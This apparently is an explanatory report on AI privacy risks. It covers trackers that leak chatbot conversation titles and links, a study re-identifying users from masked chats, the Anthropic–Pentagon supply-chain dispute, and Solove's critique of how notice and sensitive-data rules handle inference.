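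Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots from conversations, often with a lasting user identifier. A title can be as revealing as the chat. Many chatbots title conversations automatically, and tracking code commonly reports each page's title and address, so a conversation headed "Coping with chemotherapy" discloses an illness without any inference.

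Some services also gave conversations a public link with no access control. A tracker that received the link could open it and read the whole conversation. The researchers reported the problems to the companies and to European data protection authorities.

The figures count services that disclosed at least one kind of material, so the six websites did not necessarily all send out whole conversations. Some trackers started only after users accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies is a sensible precaution, as is deleting shared links. But pressure from advertising is growing. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI began an advertising pilot with the company Criteo in early 2026 for American users of free ChatGPT.

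Removing the identifier would not always protect the user. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one person, out of at most 12 possible users whose identities the researchers could check. One success in 30 is a modest result, but a tracker that collects a user's titles for years would have more data to use.

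An assessor should record the traffic from the app or web page as well as read the provider's description of its servers, because a trusted execution environment cannot protect a prompt that a tracking script has copied from the screen.

### Usage policies and the Pentagon dispute

Providers also forbid certain uses in their terms, which they can enforce by closing accounts. Hussain and Vincent describe how, in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media. To notice such misuse, a provider needs to see what its customers are doing. A service that hides every conversation from its own staff protects patients asking about their symptoms, but it also protects people building monitoring tools.

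AI companies have a harder time imposing limits on governments. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

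In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

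The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A provider uses that same ability to make a model refuse surveillance work. If the ruling stands, companies that want government contracts will have a reason to give up that ability.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, in February 2026. Hussain and Vincent report that the agreement relies on contractual limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance, and on running the models only in the cloud. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance in classified systems. An agency may also not regard buying location records from a broker as mass surveillance. Neither Anthropic's condition nor a limit on domestic surveillance protects people in other countries.

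### Why notice and sensitive-data rules struggle

Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that inference undermines two of privacy law's main tools.

Under notice and consent, a company tells people what it collects, and they accept or refuse. Solove's example is the American retailer Target, which predicted pregnancies from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. Customers knew that the shop recorded their purchases, but not that they were disclosing a pregnancy. Companies keep discovering new inferences, so even an honest notice cannot list them all. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, adds that models learn from many people's data, so one customer's refusal does not stop a shop from learning the signs of pregnancy.

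The other tool is special protection for sensitive data, such as health or religion. If the law ignores inferences, a company can avoid the rule by inferring an illness instead of asking about it. StateScoop reports that American state laws often exclude inferences from deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data, although California's law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. Protecting all data from which someone could infer an illness would make a shopping list sensitive. Solove's earlier article *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), summarised on his site TeachPrivacy, concludes that nearly all personal data could then qualify. The EU's Court of Justice moved in that direction in 2022, when it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data because it may reveal sexual orientation.

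Solove overstates some of the evidence. He writes that researchers inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy and race correctly 95% of the time. Those figures, from a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, are AUCs, not shares of correct guesses, and an AUC of 0.65 is not far above chance (0.5). He also treats consent as the GDPR's general rule, though companies can often rely on other legal grounds. Neither correction undermines his main argument, which is that notice fails whenever a company draws a conclusion people did not expect.

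An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the law should regulate a model's ability to make inferences as well as the data. That would be hard to apply to general models, because the knowledge that lets an LLM work out that a writer lives in Winnipeg also lets it answer questions about Canada. Rules about use are more practical, because a legislature can forbid insurers to set prices by inferred illness without deciding whether data about vitamins counts as health data.

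Technical controls can work where notices and labels fail, because keeping data on a phone or away from an assistant's tools protects it even if nobody has classified it as sensitive. But software can't decide whether a shop that lawfully holds a customer's receipts may act on what it infers from them. An assessor should ask the company what it infers about people and who receives those inferences, because a company can truthfully say it collects no health data while selling a list of people who probably have diabetes.
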